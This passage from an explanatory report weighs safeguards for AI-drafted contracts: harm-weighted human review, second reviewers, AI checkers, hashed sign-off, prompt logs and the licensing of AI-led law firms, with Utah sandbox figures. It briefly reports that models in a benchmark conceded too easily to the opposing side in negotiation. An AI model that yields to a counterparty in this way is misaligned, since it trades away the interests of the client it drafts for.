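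| Review | Minutes on each important clause | Minutes on each other clause | Average faults missed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same time on every clause | 4 | 4 | 0.75 | $15,600 |
| More time on important clauses | 8 | 3 | 0.75 | $750 |

Both reviews take two hours and miss the same number of faults, but the second misses only cheap ones.

The hard part is deciding which clauses are important. The lawyer should rank each clause by the worst thing that could go wrong with it. If a liability cap depends on the definition of "Fees", the definition should rank as high as the cap. Ranking won't reveal missing clauses, so the lawyer also needs a list of subjects the contract must cover, such as data breaches, and should not build that list from the draft.

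Some organisations divide the work by type of document. Walmart used a chatbot only for minor purchases, and Garfield.Law has a lawyer check the documents its language model writes. Opinion 512 lets the depth of review vary with the task. But nobody appears to have tested whether sorting clauses by the harm they could cause reduces losses, so for now people recommend the practice mostly on the basis of calculations.

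### A second reviewer

Two reviewers who each catch 60% of faults will usually catch fewer than 84% together, the rate they would reach if their misses were independent (1 − 0.4²). Both read the same finished text, so both tend to overlook what it leaves out, and each may relax because the other is checking. Lawyers and a bank manager on both sides of the General Motors filing handled the drafts without stopping the mistake. If the lenders were right that a second paralegal had spotted it, the procedure failed to get it corrected even after a reviewer had caught it.

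A second reviewer adds more by starting from different information than the first. The second reviewer could read the client's instructions and write down what the contract has to do before opening the draft, or could be a specialist. Kingsland's water superintendent recognised a wrong fee that the city manager and council had missed, but only after the ordinance had passed. The case for a second reviewer rests on examples like this one, since no trial on contracts appears to have compared one reader with two.

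### A second model as checker

A second model costs far less than a second lawyer. It is most useful when it is given the client's instructions along with the draft and asked to quote the clause that carries out each instruction. If it finds no clause for "data breaches uncapped", it has caught an omission that a reader could easily have missed. It could have helped in version B only if someone had typed in what the customer told its lawyer.

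Researchers have measured AI checkers more than any other practice here, though on related tasks. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the systems together found more errors than the best one alone, so using several different checkers works better than using one, though none of them caught some of the deletions. The main drawback is false alarms, which were common in the study of legal citations.

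Suppose a checker catches 80% of faulty clauses and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. In 100 contracts of 30 clauses each, with 2% of clauses faulty:

- 60 clauses are faulty, and the checker flags 48 of them.
- 2,940 clauses are sound, and it flags 294 of those.

Only 48 of the 342 flags (14%) mark real faults, though three or four flags per contract is still manageable. However, a lawyer who reads only the flagged clauses would approve the other 12 faulty ones unread. RedlineBench suggests another limit, since its models conceded too easily to the other side. A checker with the same tendency would find broken cross-references but let through terms that favour the other side.

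### Sign-off by a named person

Sign-off can prevent a document from taking effect before anyone responsible has looked at it, which the two federal judges said happened with their orders. It does not improve the draft itself. It works best if the approval applies to one exact version. The signing software can store a hash of the approved file, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does, and refuse to release a contract whose hash differs, so that a late, silent edit would cancel the approval.

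Young doubts that the human check at Garfield.Law will be worthwhile for much longer. He told Thomas that its lawyers seldom need to adjust a document, so the person in the loop "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". Rare corrections could mean that the drafts are good, or that the lawyers have stopped looking closely. The firm could find out which by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many its lawyers catch.

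The trial on default judgments gives Young's view some support, because students who used an AI assistant did slightly worse on one requirement than the assistant did alone. That requirement posed a narrow question that could be answered from the case file, much like those in the routine debt claims Garfield handles. Negotiated contracts are different, because the reviewer often has information about the client that the tool lacks.

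Sign-off also gives clients and regulators somebody to hold responsible, whether or not it catches errors. Lund questions whether existing complaints systems are ready for services in which no individual lawyer exercised any judgement. At Garfield, named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's work under the regulator's rules, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*.

### Keeping prompts and versions

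A useful record contains the prompt, any playbook or template sent with it, the model's name and version, each draft, and the name of whoever approved the final text. With this record, a firm can find the edit that introduced a fault and other contracts with the same fault. If a new model version starts leaving out carve-outs, for example, the firm can list every contract it drafted with that version and ask for amendments before anyone suffers a loss.

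Parties could require each other to keep such records, but they seldom seem to address AI in their contracts. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 technology agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that terms specific to AI were rare.

Records may also end up in court, as they did in the Delaware case *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*. According to Alston & Bird, Krafton had promised another $250 million for a game studio it bought if the studio met its revenue targets. Krafton could dismiss the studio's leaders only for reasons such as gross misconduct. When the studio looked likely to meet the targets, Krafton's chief executive asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying. The judge quoted the chats and matched three of ChatGPT's strategies to his later actions. She ordered Krafton to reinstate the studio's chief executive and extended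 the period for meeting the targets by more than eight months. The parties are still litigating damages.

A drafter's logs could be just as damaging. If the drafter had asked a tool to make a termination clause hard to notice, the other side would have good evidence of deception.

Courts disagree about when AI chats are protected from disclosure. In June 2026, Justice Rhonda Fischer of the Nassau County Supreme Court in New York blocked a demand that OpenAI hand over the ChatGPT records of John Recchio, a former company president who is representing himself in a lawsuit. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) reports that she treated the records as work product, meaning material prepared for litigation. The other side plans to appeal. Earlier that year, a federal judge in New York refused to protect a criminal defendant's chats with Claude, partly because Claude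 is not a lawyer.

Other rulings conflict, according to a draft committee report on legal technology in the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026). A Massachusetts judge reasoned that AI is a tool, not a person, so its output does not reveal a lawyer's thinking. A federal judge in Michigan also called ChatGPT a tool, but concluded that a user's exchanges with it reveal the user's own thinking and are protected.

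Even the protective rulings would probably not cover most drafting. People usually write a contract to make a deal, not to prepare for a lawsuit, so their prompts are not work product. A lawyer's prompts may fall under attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential. But that privilege belongs to the client, so in version B the customer could use its own lawyer's prompts in a malpractice claim.

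It makes more sense to keep prompt logs than to delete them, and to write prompts on the assumption that a judge may read them. Courts can punish parties who expect a lawsuit and destroy evidence, and an honest drafter who deletes the logs loses the best proof of what they asked for. No study appears to measure whether keeping records prevents errors, but *Krafton* leaves little doubt that such records can decide a dispute.

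### Licensing the provider

Regulators can also build these practices into a licence. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) licensed Garfield.Law, which helps businesses in England pursue debts of up to £10,000, on 14 March 2025, according to its *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)*. Approval took eight months, Goodman reports, and the SRA required that the AI system not propose case law and that it get the client's approval for every step. The SRA also checked Garfield's safeguards on confidentiality, conflicts of interest and hallucinations, according to New Law Journal.

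The ban on case law removes the best-known kind of hallucination with little drawback, since routine debt claims seldom need case law. Client approval protects well against a wrong name or sum, but poorly against a legal mistake the client cannot recognise. The lawyer's check on model-written documents gives some protection against such mistakes. Garfield's public entry in the register lists only general conditions, so customers who look there will not learn about the limits on its AI.

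In February 2026 the SRA also authorised LawFairy. Its software decides the rule-based parts of immigration cases and flags questions of judgement, such as whether an applicant is credible, for a person. Thomas reported in April that no other jurisdiction had followed the SRA's approach, and quoted Swedish lawyer Daniel Lundqvist as saying that the SRA allows it only in narrow, standardised areas. Neither firm appears to have published error or complaint figures.

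AI-first law firms, such as Crosby, use AI for much of the work and have their own lawyers take responsibility for it. Clients can sue a licensed lawyer for malpractice, and the firm that chooses the tool also pays for its mistakes. A tool maker whose terms cap its liability at $100 has much less reason to care about errors. How well the law firms' approach protects clients depends on how many documents each lawyer approves. At eight minutes a clause, checking a 30-clause contract thoroughly takes four hours, so a lawyer could approve two in an eight-hour day. A lawyer who approves 40 a day has 12 minutes for each. Clients could reasonably ask how many documents each lawyer approves a day, but no such firm appears to have published that number or its error rate.

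### What Utah's experiment measured

Utah has published the most data on new kinds of legal provider. In August 2020 its Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies offer services that the usual rules forbid while the regulator watches for harm. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports 14 complaints in 76,216 services up to January 2024. Nine alleged a defined harm, such as a wrong legal result. The regulator also audited three providers and found no material harm.

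Cornett and colleagues give the complaint rate as both one in 4,011 services and under 0.01%, but their counts work out to about one in 5,400, or 0.018%. These rates are all very low, but complaints are a poor measure of faulty documents. In the English wills study, a quarter of the wills failed, while 79% of recent buyers in a separate survey were happy with the quality. End-of-life planning, including wills, was Utah's most common service for much of the first two years, and errors in these documents may not surface for decades. Cornett and colleagues work at IAALS, the research institute whose model Utah largely followed, though they acknowledge that the data on quality are very limited.

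The figures also provide little evidence about AI, because lawyers or their staff, sometimes using software, provided 79% of the services. The only provider authorised to work with little or no lawyer involvement never launched. According to the Utah Supreme Court committee's draft, three companies offered services that were partly software, and only one of them, Superlegal, reviewed contracts. The draft describes the sandbox as "ahead of its time" because the sandbox opened two years before ChatGPT.

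Supervision also took a lot of staff time. Two full-time employees and a volunteer board ran the sandbox, which needed more employees, according to the draft. A separate AI office in Utah's state government has five staff and has overseen three companies since May 2024. At that ratio, close supervision could not cover every tool that drafts contracts.

The sandbox is due to end in autumn 2027, according to the Utah Supreme Court's *Full Committee Meeting* (2026). For legal technology, the August 2026 draft proposes replacing it with an exception to the ban on unauthorised practice of law. Companies could offer AI legal services if they clearly warned users that the tool is not a lawyer, can make mistakes and does not keep information confidential. Users could still sue over harm. The committee has not decided whether to require a lawyer's involvement as well. Under its three-year pilot policy,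 Colorado expects companies that want to avoid prosecution to have lawyer supervision or quality checks.

The draft calls Texas's similar exemption recent, but it is the 1999 law that rescued Quicken Family Lawyer. Utah's exception could have the same weakness of rewarding disclaimers rather than better documents.

| Practice | Errors it stops | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Locked template | Invented references, silent edits, clashes between clauses | Long use in document assembly; no error figures for versions with a language model |
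| Clause menu with limits | Terms outside what the company has approved | Walmart reports deals and savings, not errors |
| Comparison with the approved text | Any change to wording that somebody had approved | Detection is exact by design; nobody has measured its use |
| Review that deepens with harm | The most expensive faults, if the reviewer ranks the clauses correctly | Advocated only |
| Second reviewer | Faults that need different knowledge to spot | Individual cases only |
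| Second model as checker | Wrong statements, and omissions if it has the client's instructions | Measured on papers, citations and court files, not on drafting contracts |
| Sign-off by a named person | Documents that nobody responsible has checked | Reported from use; no error figures |
| Saved prompts and versions | Repeats of a known fault; disputes about who asked for what | Used as evidence in court; effect on errors unmeasured |
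| Licensing software-led providers | Whatever the licence conditions forbid, such as invented case law at Garfield | Utah's low complaint rate, mostly for services by lawyers |
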